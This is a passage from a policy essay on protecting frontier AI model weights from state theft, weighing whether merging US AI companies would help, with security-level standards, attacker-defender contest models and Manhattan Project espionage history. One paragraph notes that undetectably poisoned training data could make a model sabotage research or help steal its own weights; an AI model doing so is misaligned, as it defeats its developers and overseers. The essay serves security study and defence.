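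This works only if the weights are much larger than the data the project needs to send out. The design is therefore better suited to a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research than to one that serves hundreds of millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues have the first kind in mind, and expect the most valuable models to be those that automate AI research inside the companies.

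Chips take the longest to prepare. The draft calls for AI chips whose memory the host computer can't access, even if an attacker fully controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for this protection, and the manufacturers don't promise that it will withstand physical attacks. Chip companies have to design such features in before manufacture, so AI companies have to request them years ahead. A merged project would have more bargaining power with chip companies, but the design work would take nearly as long. If a government merged the projects in 2027, the merged project would probably still spend a year or two below SL5.

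### Comparison with classified work

The draft borrows heavily from the rules of governments, which have protected secrets from hostile states for decades. It starts from IL6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. It takes its building rules from those for SCIFs, the sealed rooms where American officials read their most sensitive intelligence. The main differences arise because a private company can't do everything a government can.

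| | Classified work | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| People | The government investigates each person and grants a clearance | The company vets staff in five tiers, using whatever private sources the law allows |
| Rooms | The government accredits each room | The company's own security chief certifies rooms built to similar rules |
| Encryption between sites | Agencies and contractors can use devices certified to the NSA's highest standard | Companies use commercial devices of a lower standard, two in a row from different makers |
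| Cables | Unencrypted traffic needs physically protected cables | All traffic that leaves the secure area from an enclave needs them, even if encrypted |

The draft's rules are stricter than the government's on cables but weaker on personnel, and the weakness matters more if a state's best route is to recruit an employee. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough at this level and leave open whether the government must take part. They also ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own rooms, and whether laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

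Government vetting has its own problems. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances took too long for the AI industry, and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff were not US citizens. The number of people to vet is less of an obstacle. If five companies each had 5,000 people to vet, the total of 25,000 would be about 0.6% of the number the government already had under continuous vetting in 2025, although a first investigation takes more work than monitoring someone already cleared. It would be harder to decide what to do with key researchers who could not get a clearance. A single project would face this problem just as several would, unless it could manage without those researchers.

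The draft also has an unsolved staffing problem. Everyone who uses the secure network must sit in a sealed area, and only people in the top tier, which is meant for those who look after the weights, may enter it without an escort. A project with 1,000 researchers on the network would have to put them all in the top tier or have top-tier staff watch them continuously. If one escort could watch five people, the second option would require 200 escorts. A merger would change the number of escorts needed only if it changed the number of researchers.

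Location is a similar problem. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to data centres in the desert. The draft allows a project to keep offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same building rules as the data centres, including shielding against radio signals and almost no windows. Each office is another site to build and guard.

Classified storage protects a model's weights only if every copy is kept there, including the copies that researchers use during development. According to Anthropic's February report, versions of Claude adapted for national security work run on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, and users need at least a secret clearance. But the most capable of these versions was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold to the public through ordinary clouds, so a spy who wanted Sonnet 4.5 could try to steal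 a copy from those instead.

### What a merger would save

Whether a government could afford to protect several projects depends on which costs each extra project adds. The table groups the main costs by what makes them grow.

| Grows with | Examples | Effect of merging three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Writing standards, designing secure chips, researching better defences, studying foreign attackers | A large saving if each project would have done this work alone, none if they would have shared it |
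| Number of projects | Senior security teams, checks of separate software, insider-threat offices | Falls by up to two-thirds |
| Headcount | Vetting, monitoring, escorts | Falls only if the merged project has fewer staff |
| Sites | Guards, alarms, shielded rooms, protected cables | Falls only if the merged project closes sites |
| Computing capacity | Shielded racks, inspection of chips | None, for the same number of chips |

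Some invented figures show how these costs combine. Suppose the common work in the first row costs 40 units, each project needs 10 units for its own security team and software checks, and everything that depends on staff, sites and chips costs 50 units in total. Three projects that share nothing pay 200 units, because each does the common work itself. Sharing that work cuts the total to 120 (40 + 3 × 10 + 50), and merging into one project of the same combined size cuts it to 100. If the merged project then tripled its staff, and staff accounted for 30 of the 50 units, its total would rise to 160, more than the three projects pay when they share the work.

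These savings assume the merged project has one security team and one set of software. At first it would have three of each. Thiergart argued that complexity itself gives attackers more ways in, and that SL5 requires radically simpler systems. If the project connected the three companies' networks before retiring two of them, the combined network would be more complex than any of the originals. The merger might not simplify the project's systems for several years.

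A single project has one set of software to check instead of three, as Hadshar's critic pointed out, but this saves less work than it seems because companies use much of the same software. If 80% of each company's code is common to all three and the companies share their results, checking everything takes 1.4 times as much work as checking one set, not three times. An enclave runs as little software as possible, which reduces the work further.

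Using security products from different makers makes a secret safer when an attacker has to defeat all of them. The draft standard relies on this when it places two encryption devices from different makers one after the other. If each device has a 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 1%. But if two companies hold equally useful models and use one such device each, a flaw in either device is enough to let the attacker steal what they want, and the chance of that is 19%. Variety between projects only helps to keep a thief from getting everything, since a flaw in one company's software would not expose the others.

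A merger would also pool the companies' computers, but the enclave rules would make them hard to use together. Training a model across several data centres means constantly moving large amounts of data between them. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out such training. They suggest, speculatively, that some kinds of training might work if couriers carried disks between sites once a day. A merged project might therefore have to choose between using its combined computing power and meeting SL5. The three companies would face this choice less if they stayed separate, because each would have less computing power to spread across sites.

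Extra copies of the weights weaken the data limits too. Under a limit of 50 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes from one enclave takes about 15 months. If a merged project ran the same model in three enclaves and a thief got into all of them, the thief could take a different third from each and finish in about five months. If the weights are worth guarding for six months, the thief would then have them while they were still valuable. Three companies with a different model in each enclave would not have this problem, because thirds of different models don't combine into a working one.

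### Testing the estimate of two to five projects

Hadshar thought the US government could bring two to five projects to SL4 and maybe SL5. Much of the security work would grow little with the number of projects, which supports her view. Once a chip company has designed a secure chip, it can sell it to five customers as easily as to one. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified assessments of foreign threats, and officials can share the same assessment with several companies, although more people then know what it contains. The costs of vetting staff and guarding sites depend mostly on the size of the industry rather than the number of projects.

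The most likely limit is the supply of expert staff. Each project needs senior people who understand how state attackers work and have the authority to stop colleagues from cutting corners. Suppose the government could lend, or the companies could hire, 300 such people. That is enough for five projects if each needs 60, three if each needs 100, and only one if each needs 200. Hadshar's range is plausible if the minimum team is fairly small. A merger would help most if the minimum is large, because an understaffed security team may fail to stop a state at all.

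At least some of this shortage seems to come from the companies' own priorities, since Anthropic and OpenAI both recently moved staff to security work when they decided to. These people can fix software and tighten access, but not all of them will know how a foreign intelligence service operates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures for protecting insights at the highest levels might need government support and years of preparation.

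Secrets shared by five projects at SL4 would be less safe than secrets held by one project at SL4. If each project had a 3% chance of losing its weights to standard state operations in a year, the chance that at least one lost them would be 5.9% for two projects and 14.1% for five. Even if Hadshar is right about what the government can provide, a government that wanted to keep the total risk below 10% would have to stop at three projects or go beyond SL4.

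AI may also make it cheaper to attack every project. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers hacking with its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed teams had over individuals. If ten people with AI can now do what 100 people did in 2024, a project that was at SL3 then may no longer stop a criminal gang, and a state can run more operations for the same money. Defenders can use AI too, and OpenAI does, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). But each project has to keep up with attackers, and the slowest will be the easiest target.

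SL4 therefore seems a realistic aim for two or three projects, and it is possible for five if they share most of the work. The number of projects is a smaller obstacle to SL5 than the unsolved technical problems, which would delay one project as much as five.

### Whether anything would stop a top-priority operation

Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought that no defence could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives this view some support. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, and such data might make a model sabotage research or help to steal its own weights. They also warn that someone can install a back door in a chip during manufacture that bypasses every other defence. An attacker with a billion dollars and several years can try both methods and recruit an employee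 as well.

Projects with several sites rely on encryption to protect traffic between them, and that protection has also become less certain. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to some encryption, although American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Encrypting traffic twice, with devices from different makers, protects against a mistake by one maker but not against a weakness in the mathematics both use. Spies may also record encrypted traffic now and read it later if they learn to break the encryption. This matters more for training methods than for weights, which are soon out of date.

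RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) responds to such doubts by proposing to protect a system that does much less, an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models. Data diodes let data pass in only one direction, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components work as intended. The software stays fixed, and few people can enter. RAND believes builders could start today with proven technology, and recommends these centres for national security and emergency response.

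This is a good answer for a finished model with few users, but a weaker one for a research project, where the software changes daily, data keeps arriving from outside, and hundreds of people need access to experiments. A spy can also steal the weights from the research project before they reach the secure centre. Even if RAND is right, a frontier project could protect its finished models from a leading state while its research remained exposed.

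Thiergart replies more modestly that good defences can at least make an attack far more expensive. Slowing down copying also helps the defender. If copying the weights takes 15 months and the project replaces its best model every six, a thief who starts on each new model never finishes copying it while it is still the best. This holds even if the thief is inside the network undetected the whole time. Limits on copying speed don't protect algorithmic insights, which are too small for them to stop.

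## Whether a single project would draw stronger attacks

The calculations so far have assumed that attackers try equally hard no matter how the United States organises its AI projects. But Davidson and Hadshar expect that a merger would make China try harder to steal the weights and start sooner, so it might succeed even against better defences.

### What a merger would tell China

In their argument, the US government combines the companies and gives the merged project far more money. Chinese leaders infer that Washington thinks AI will decide the rivalry between the two countries and intends to dominate, and they conclude that China must commit just as fully. The merged project may also build better models, which are more worth stealing, and gain a lead that China can't close without stealing. China therefore assigns more spies and hackers to the project, and does so earlier, while the project's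 defences are still incomplete.

Those defences would be weak at first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that frontier companies were far from ready for a hostile state's high-priority attacks, and that the same gaps would let a competent adversary compromise a national project. Beijing would hear of a merger within hours, but secure chips take years to develop.

The merger probably could not be kept secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that satellites could easily spot a Manhattan Project for AI, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rival states would rationally treat an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They conclude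 that this would justify spying and even military action. Both works are about racing to build superintelligence rather than merging companies, and several companies racing with government help might alarm China just as much.

China may also have received most of the signal already. In October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze pointed out in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. But some Chinese beliefs could still shift. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) gave the impression that Chinese AI companies had begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. An American merger might persuade them, or their government, to take superintelligence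 seriously too.

The argument that a single project would draw stronger attacks depends heavily on how hard China is already trying. If it currently uses standard operations against AI companies (OC4 on RAND's scale) and a merger prompted a top-priority one (OC5), the budget could rise a hundredfold. If frontier AI is already one of its few top priorities, it has much less room to escalate. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know which is true.

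### A contest between thief and defender

A simple model shows how much extra effort by the attacker would cancel the benefit of merging. Suppose a theft succeeds with probability a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's, measured in the same units. If the two efforts are equal, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding.

| Situation | Attack | Defence | Chance of theft |
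|---|---|---|---|
| Thief attacks one of three projects | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Merged project, same attack | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Merged project, attack triples | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Thief attacks all three projects | 10 on each | 10 at each | 87.5% that at least one falls |

Against an attacker who would have targeted only one project, merging helps only if defence grows faster than attack. The table assumes that the merged project's defence equals the sum of the three old ones. If it reached only 20, because the companies' security teams had duplicated much of each other's work, the attacker would need to double its effort rather than triple it to get back to an even chance.

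A thief who would have attacked all three projects can aim all 30 units at one target after a merger, but the chance of theft still falls from 87.5% to 50%. To bring it back to 87.5%, the thief would have to use 210 units, seven times as many as before. So an attack on the merged project that is three times as strong as the attack on any one company is not enough to show that merging has failed, because the attacker may only have stopped dividing its forces.

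Timing matters too, because attacks may intensify before defences improve. Suppose China triples its effort against one target as soon as the government announces the merger, while the defence starts at 10 and takes two years to reach 30. The yearly chance of theft is then 75% at first, 60% when the defence reaches 20, and 50% at the end. If China would otherwise have kept up its old attack on one company, the merger raises the risk of theft for two years and doesn't lower it after that.

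*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes richer versions of this contest, in which two sides divide limited budgets among several places and whoever commits more to a place wins it. If the defender must hold all n places and the attacker needs only one, the defender's chances are the same as if it had to hold a single place against an attacker with n times the budget. If the attacker's budget is Y and the defender's total budget is X, the attacker's chance of winning is nY/(2X) when nY ≤ X, and 1 − X/(2nY) otherwise.

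With 30 units of defence and 10 of attack, three projects that hold the same secret lose it 50% of the time, while a merged project loses it 16.7% of the time. If the attacker triples its budget, the merged project's risk also rises to 50%. In this model, merging n projects reduces the risk unless the attacker's total budget grows at least n-fold. The model favours separate companies in one respect, because it assumes that a single defender divides the whole budget sensibly among them. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) found that such a defender sometimes does best not to defend at all, and gains nothing from defending if there are very many fronts, even with an advantage on each.

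Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested games of this kind on 96 students. Defenders had to hold four targets to win a prize of 200 tokens, and attackers had to take one. When the attackers' prize doubled from 40 tokens to 80, their share of wins rose from 51% to 68% under the a/(a + d) rule, and from 33% to 68% under a rule by which the larger effort always won. The defenders' average effort didn't rise under either rule. The experiment is weak evidence about merging itself, because students playing for about $25 are a poor model of an intelligence service and the number of targets never changed. It does support Davidson and Hadshar's argument about motivation, since attackers with more to gain won more often.

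### Whether higher costs would deter China

A reader of the essay objected that stronger security makes theft harder for everyone, so China should be less inclined to try. Hadshar agreed that this holds if nothing else changes, but she thought the added difficulty would deter China less than other thieves, because China is more competent and wants the weights more to begin with. A merger might also make China want the weights more, if it expected to lose the race without them.

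The contest model can show when each of them is right. Suppose a thief values the secret at V, can see the defence's strength, d, and picks the effort that maximises expected gain minus effort. That effort is √(Vd) − d. If V is no larger than d, an attack isn't worth making. The next table compares an attack on one of three projects, each with a defence of 10, with one on a merged project with a defence of 30.

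| Thief | Value of the secret to the thief | One of three: effort and chance of theft | Merged: effort and chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 20 | 4 units, 29% | No attack |
| Middling state | 40 | 10 units, 50% | 5 units, 13% |
| Leading state | 1,000 | 90 units, 90% | 143 units, 83% |

Better defence makes the gang give up and the middling state halve its effort. But the leading state spends more, even without any signal from Washington, because the secret is still worth far more than the cost of overcoming the defence. Its chance of success falls by only seven percentage points. If the merger also tripled the value that the leading state put on the secret, that chance would return to 90%.

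Merging should therefore do more to keep model weights from criminals and minor states than from China. Forethought published the same conclusion, arguing that fewer thieves could manage a harder theft, while China would have more reason to try. Criminals also learn little from a merger about how much a model would be worth to them.

Weaker thieves are also more likely to stay out when they have fewer targets. In the version of the game in which the larger effort always wins, Kovenock and colleagues calculated that an attacker whose prize is worth 40 tokens, facing a defender whose prize is worth 200, should stay out 20% of the time if there are four targets. Their formula gives 80% if there is only one.

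This protection could fail indirectly. If China stole the weights, a gang that couldn't steal them from the American project might be able to steal the copy on Chinese computers.

### Comparing projects at equal capability

Another reader thought Davidson and Hadshar made the wrong comparison. On any given date, a merged project with more resources would probably have a better model than separate companies, so more thieves would want it. The reader proposed comparing the two arrangements when their models are equally capable, even if they reach that point in different years. The model is then worth the same to a thief under either arrangement, and the merged project guards it better, so merging reduces the risk. If the merged project reaches that capability sooner, that is a separate effect to weigh.

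Davidson replied that China would try harder even at equal capability, simply because the US government had chosen to pool everything and build AGI as soon as possible. The reader answered that this argument relied on something like imitation or rivalry for its own sake, not on China's rational self-interest, and suggested that the essay refer to China's "motivation" instead of its "incentive", which it now does.

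A merger of American AI projects would give a rational Chinese government reason to attack harder. Chinese officials can't test unreleased American models, but American officials may have seen the results of such tests. A step as costly and disruptive as a merger would be good evidence that those results were extraordinary. The evidence would be weaker if the United States had merged the projects to make AI safer, a possibility one reader raised, but Hadshar thought this much less likely than a merger to beat China. She also admitted that she was somewhat confused about the incentives to attack, and held only tentatively that they would differ between one project and several of equal capability.

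The reader's method also shows a disadvantage of merging. If a merged project builds a dangerous model a year earlier than separate companies would have, its security staff have a year less to prepare, and some of the work on SL5 can't be done much faster by spending more. The project could use its lead to pause while its defences catch up, which is harder for companies with rivals close behind. The merged project also may not be faster, since bureaucracy could slow it down.

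One reader argued that stealing a model does little harm until models are dangerous in themselves or able to automate AI research. Hadshar accepted that an early theft might matter less, but was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous. Her doubt looked justified by December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were still at about SL3 and AI systems were already doing research inside the companies. An early break-in can also have lasting effects, because an employee recruited by the attackers can stay at the company for years after the first stolen weights are out of date.

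### Losing everything at once

A thief who robs a merged project may get everything, rather than only what one of several companies holds. The formula from Paarporn and Marden covers a secret that all three companies hold. If each company holds a different secret of equal value, the attacker gains a third of the total with each success, and the average loss depends only on the two budgets and the total value, not on the number of places. The table again uses 30 units of defence and 10 of attack. The last row assumes that the three thefts succeed or fail independently.

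| | Three projects | Merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a secret that all three held | 50% | 16.7% |
| Average share lost of secrets that only one held | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Chance of losing all of those separate secrets | 0.5% | 16.7% |

Merging the projects clearly helps protect model weights if the projects' weights are of similar quality. For methods that only one company knows, merging leaves the average loss unchanged but replaces frequent small losses with rare losses of everything. That is worse if the methods are worth more together than apart, unless the merged project is compartmentalized so that one theft can't expose them all.

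A hostile state might try to stop the American effort instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating steps a state could take, from spying on a rival's staff, to secretly spoiling its training runs, to attacking its data centres. A spy with access to the weights might be able to copy or corrupt them. But to halt American progress, a saboteur has to disable every project, so breaching the weakest one is not enough. If three projects each have 10 units of defence and each face 10 units of attack, the chance of disabling all three is 12.5%. If they merge into one project with 30 units of defence, and it faces all 30 units of attack, the chance of disabling it is 50%.

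Concentration can be the better defence even against sabotage. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, studied networks in which a successful attack can spread from one point to the next. They found that in many circumstances it is best to connect everything through one centre and spend the whole defence budget there, though several centres did better under some conditions. But separate AI companies can keep working without a common centre, and if one loses its models to sabotage, the others still have theirs.

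## What leaks from secret government projects show

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of a government putting a dangerous new technology into one secret programme. It had about $2 billion, guarded fences and censors who read its scientists' letters. Soviet spies still obtained the design of its plutonium bomb from more than one person inside its most closely guarded laboratory.

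### Half a million people and one laboratory

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), and about 485,000 had worked on it by August 1945. The total is so much higher than the peak because workers kept leaving. Construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington state, lost about a fifth of their people every month. Most of the workforce built or ran plants without knowing what the project was for. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, contractors employed a couple of thousand people at most, though soldiers worked there too.

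Loose talk was common on the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several ministers in the South preached alarming sermons about uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. If the 1,500 cases arose over about two years among an average of 100,000 workers, there was about one case a year for every 130 workers. That is roughly 75 times the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, but few of these leaks would have helped anyone build a bomb.

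General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, thought its scientists had to be able to talk to each other. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the looser rules he had set by June 1943. Anyone could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively, and nobody regulated conversation beyond urging people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed both.

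The compromise would have kept one Soviet spy, the machinist David Greenglass, out of the colloquium but let in two others, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

### What the spies passed on

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* covers these three men, and two more have become publicly known since the Cold War. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) covers Oscar Seborer, and Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* covers a Soviet military intelligence officer who served in the US Army. In the table, "implosion" means squeezing plutonium with explosives to start the chain reaction.

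| Spy | Work on the project | What he passed on | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, Los Alamos | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | Investigators identified him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | Data on implosion that confirmed and added to Fuchs's | The FBI learned of him in the early 1950s, the public in the mid-1990s |
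| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Information on implosion | He confessed in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | Information on the bomb's design | Historians named him in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer, Oak Ridge and Dayton | How to make the part that starts the chain reaction | The FBI investigated him in the mid-1950s, and Russia named him in 2007 |

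Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled from the Nazis to Britain in 1933. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how he got clearance for Britain's own atomic research after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him, despite the concerns of MI5, the British security service. Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. When he joined the Manhattan Project with a British team, Groves relied on Britain's assurance that it had cleared everyone on the team.

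MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947, but he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers. It came to suspect him through Venona, a British and American project to decipher Soviet messages, and in 1949 it intercepted his mail and telephone calls. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, it again found nothing incriminating. He had by then been spying for almost eight years, much longer than the nineteen months Google took to discover what Ding had copied.

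After confessing, Fuchs identified his courier, Harry Gold, from a photograph in May 1950, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts. Hall, who had volunteered as a spy in 1944, aged 19, used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was no use against him, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Venona did implicate Hall, but he admitted nothing and the American government would not reveal its codebreaking in court, so it never charged him.

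Koval was born in Iowa, studied in Moscow and returned to the United States in 1940 as a trained agent, using his real name. The US Army drafted him, noticed his ability and posted him to Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that enriched uranium. No Soviet planner could have arranged that posting. His job measuring radiation came with a top-secret clearance and took him all over the site. According to a book review published by the CIA (2021), he drove around it every day in an Army jeep. He learned that Oak Ridge was sending the rare element polonium to Los Alamos, where Fuchs was reporting on the design of the bomb. Soviet intelligence could therefore connect two sites that Groves had tried to keep apart.

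Four of the five worked at Los Alamos. If about 4,000 people were there, including soldiers, four spies in two years is one per 2,000 people per year. This estimate is rough, and there may have been other spies who were never identified. The rate is still about a thousand times that of known spies among Americans with clearances. At one in 2,000, Hadshar's merged AI project of 1,000 people would have a 39% chance of a leak each year.

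Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other's spying, which made them more useful to the Soviet Union because it could check their reports against each other. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran its secret police, had suspected that some of the early intelligence was a trap. Even a merged project can give a thief several independent sources if several of its staff know the same secret.

### Why the project didn't stop them

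Security officers caught some spies. In 1943 they learned that Soviet agents had approached physicists at Berkeley, and they had some of the physicists drafted into the Army to get them away from sensitive work. They also dismissed several suspects from the project's laboratory in Chicago. But Wellerstein points out that they caught no spies at Los Alamos, even though they tapped phones and opened letters.

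The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies, and they did not get on. People interviewed by Smithsonian Magazine said Groves did not trust the FBI to check his scientists and preferred to use Army officers. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) describes how both agencies received warnings about the chemist Clarence Hiskey. In 1941 a former teacher told the FBI that Hiskey was a Communist. Army investigators heard much the same from his professors, but the atomic programme hired him anyway. He was soon working with Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer living illegally in New York.

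After a new tip in 1944, the Army called Hiskey up as a reserve officer, sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle, and handed the investigation of Adams to the FBI in late August. By then Adams had sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film, and Soviet intelligence had passed or was about to pass another 3,869 pages from him to the people developing the Soviet bomb. Neither man stood trial. The Army feared that a trial would reveal the project's existence, and much of the FBI's evidence came from illegal searches. Adams eventually escaped to the Soviet Union.

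In both Hiskey's case and Hall's, the government let a spy go free to protect another secret. Google had less to keep secret, and its evidence helped to convict Ding in open court. A national AI project might often prefer to move a suspect quietly to other work, which would deter few of his colleagues. Merging the companies would not by itself unite the agencies that protect them.

The need for talent also weakened vetting. In February 1942 the Navy refused a clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists in the atomic programme, because he had signed some political petitions. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the research, overruled the Navy. In a letter summarised in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush argued that it might be safer for the government to bring in scientists it had doubts about, swear them to secrecy and watch them than to leave them outside with what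 they already knew. Kassimeris and Price write that Britain also cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime.

Bush was right about Compton, who went on to direct the Chicago laboratory. But the same leniency let in Fuchs and Hiskey, and the project had no reliable way to tell the two men apart from loyal scientists with similar politics. An AI project that depended on a few hundred exceptional researchers would face the same choice. If its purpose was to beat China, managers would often have a good argument for overruling the vetters.

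The Manhattan Project did keep its secret from Germany and Japan. German intelligence tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its agents, and none got into the project. The Soviet Union had an advantage over Germany because the American Communist Party had thousands of members, many of them highly educated, and most of the atomic spies volunteered. The Department of Energy concludes that, given this advantage, it is highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented the Soviet penetration.

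### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, thinks it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a gain of two or three years.

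*David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, gives a plausible reason for a gain of that size. The simplest atomic bomb uses highly enriched uranium, which Soviet plants did not produce until 1951. A plutonium bomb was possible earlier but required implosion, a harder design that Fuchs had supplied. The first Soviet bomb copied that design because Soviet scientists were under pressure to finish quickly.

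Other historians are wary of putting any figure on the time saved. Wellerstein thinks it is hard to quantify because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. They also learned much from the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published days after it bombed Hiroshima. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that uranium shortages and war damage to industry slowed the Soviet programme more than physics did. An American and British trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium at the time. According to Holloway, the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, about 300,000 of them finding or mining uranium.

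Soviet leaders also didn't always act on the secrets they obtained. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, and nobody acted on it. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's view that visible American action can change how hard a rival tries, although destroying a city is a much stronger signal than merging AI companies.

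### Weak links inside one programme

A single programme can include many organisations. The Manhattan Project relied on British vetting for Fuchs, and it worked with a Canadian laboratory at Chalk River where two more scientists, Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, spied for the Soviet Union. May visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944. An American AI project that took in Google DeepMind's London staff would probably have to rely partly on British checks.

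The same problem arises with suppliers, as it did with the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. As the security researcher Jeffrey explains in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on it, used that access to reach others, and stole many of its plans and designs. In a separate theft in 2016, someone took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees, only one of whom worked in IT.

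The formula for several projects also applies to a single project's suppliers. If 50 suppliers each hold a useful part of a secret and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Merging AI companies would lower this figure only if the merged project used fewer suppliers or told them less. If three companies all send their training recipes to Mercor, one supplier could leak them, whereas a merged project that spread the same work among ten firms would have ten suppliers that could leak.

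Vetting staff creates another target. Jeffrey also describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. A spy could use these forms to find people to bribe or blackmail. If the government vetted every frontier researcher, it would have to protect a similar file on each of them, whether they worked for one project or five.

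People who maintain computer networks are a weak link too, because they can often open files they don't need to read. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, had worked as a system administrator for the agency. Its director said at the time that it had about 1,000 system administrators, and soon announced plans to cut their number by 90%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year, the cut would reduce expected leaks from one a decade to one a century.

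Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting secret documents to an online chat group in 2022, when he was 20. He seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends there. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but they didn't remove his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet. More than a million Americans held top-secret clearances at the time, though far fewer could have opened the files he posted.

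Snowden, Teixeira and Koval all had support jobs that gave them wider access than most of the specialists they worked with. A merged AI project would need support staff to run its networks, and one of them might be able to reach information that three companies had held separately.

### Secrets that held

All these secrets came out, as did the ones Grimes studied. British codebreaking in the Second World War is a counterexample. About 9,000 people worked at its centre, Bletchley Park, by early 1945, yet Germany kept using the broken ciphers until the end of the war, and most of the British public learned about the codebreaking only in 1974.

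If all 9,000 could have told the public at any time in those 29 years, a leak rate of about 2.7 per million people per year, below the lowest of Grimes's rates, would have given the secret an even chance of lasting. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park for about a year, gave deciphered German messages to the Soviet Union during the war. The Department of Energy thinks he was also probably the first to tell Moscow about the atomic bomb. Bletchley Park, like the Manhattan Project, kept its secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, which had sympathisers inside.

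Stealth aircraft programs more closely resemble the realistic alternative to a merger, because rival companies held the secrets under government supervision. In the mid-1970s, Lockheed and Northrop competed to build an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Northrop developed the B-2 bomber, and Lockheed developed the F-117, which first flew in 1981. The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988.

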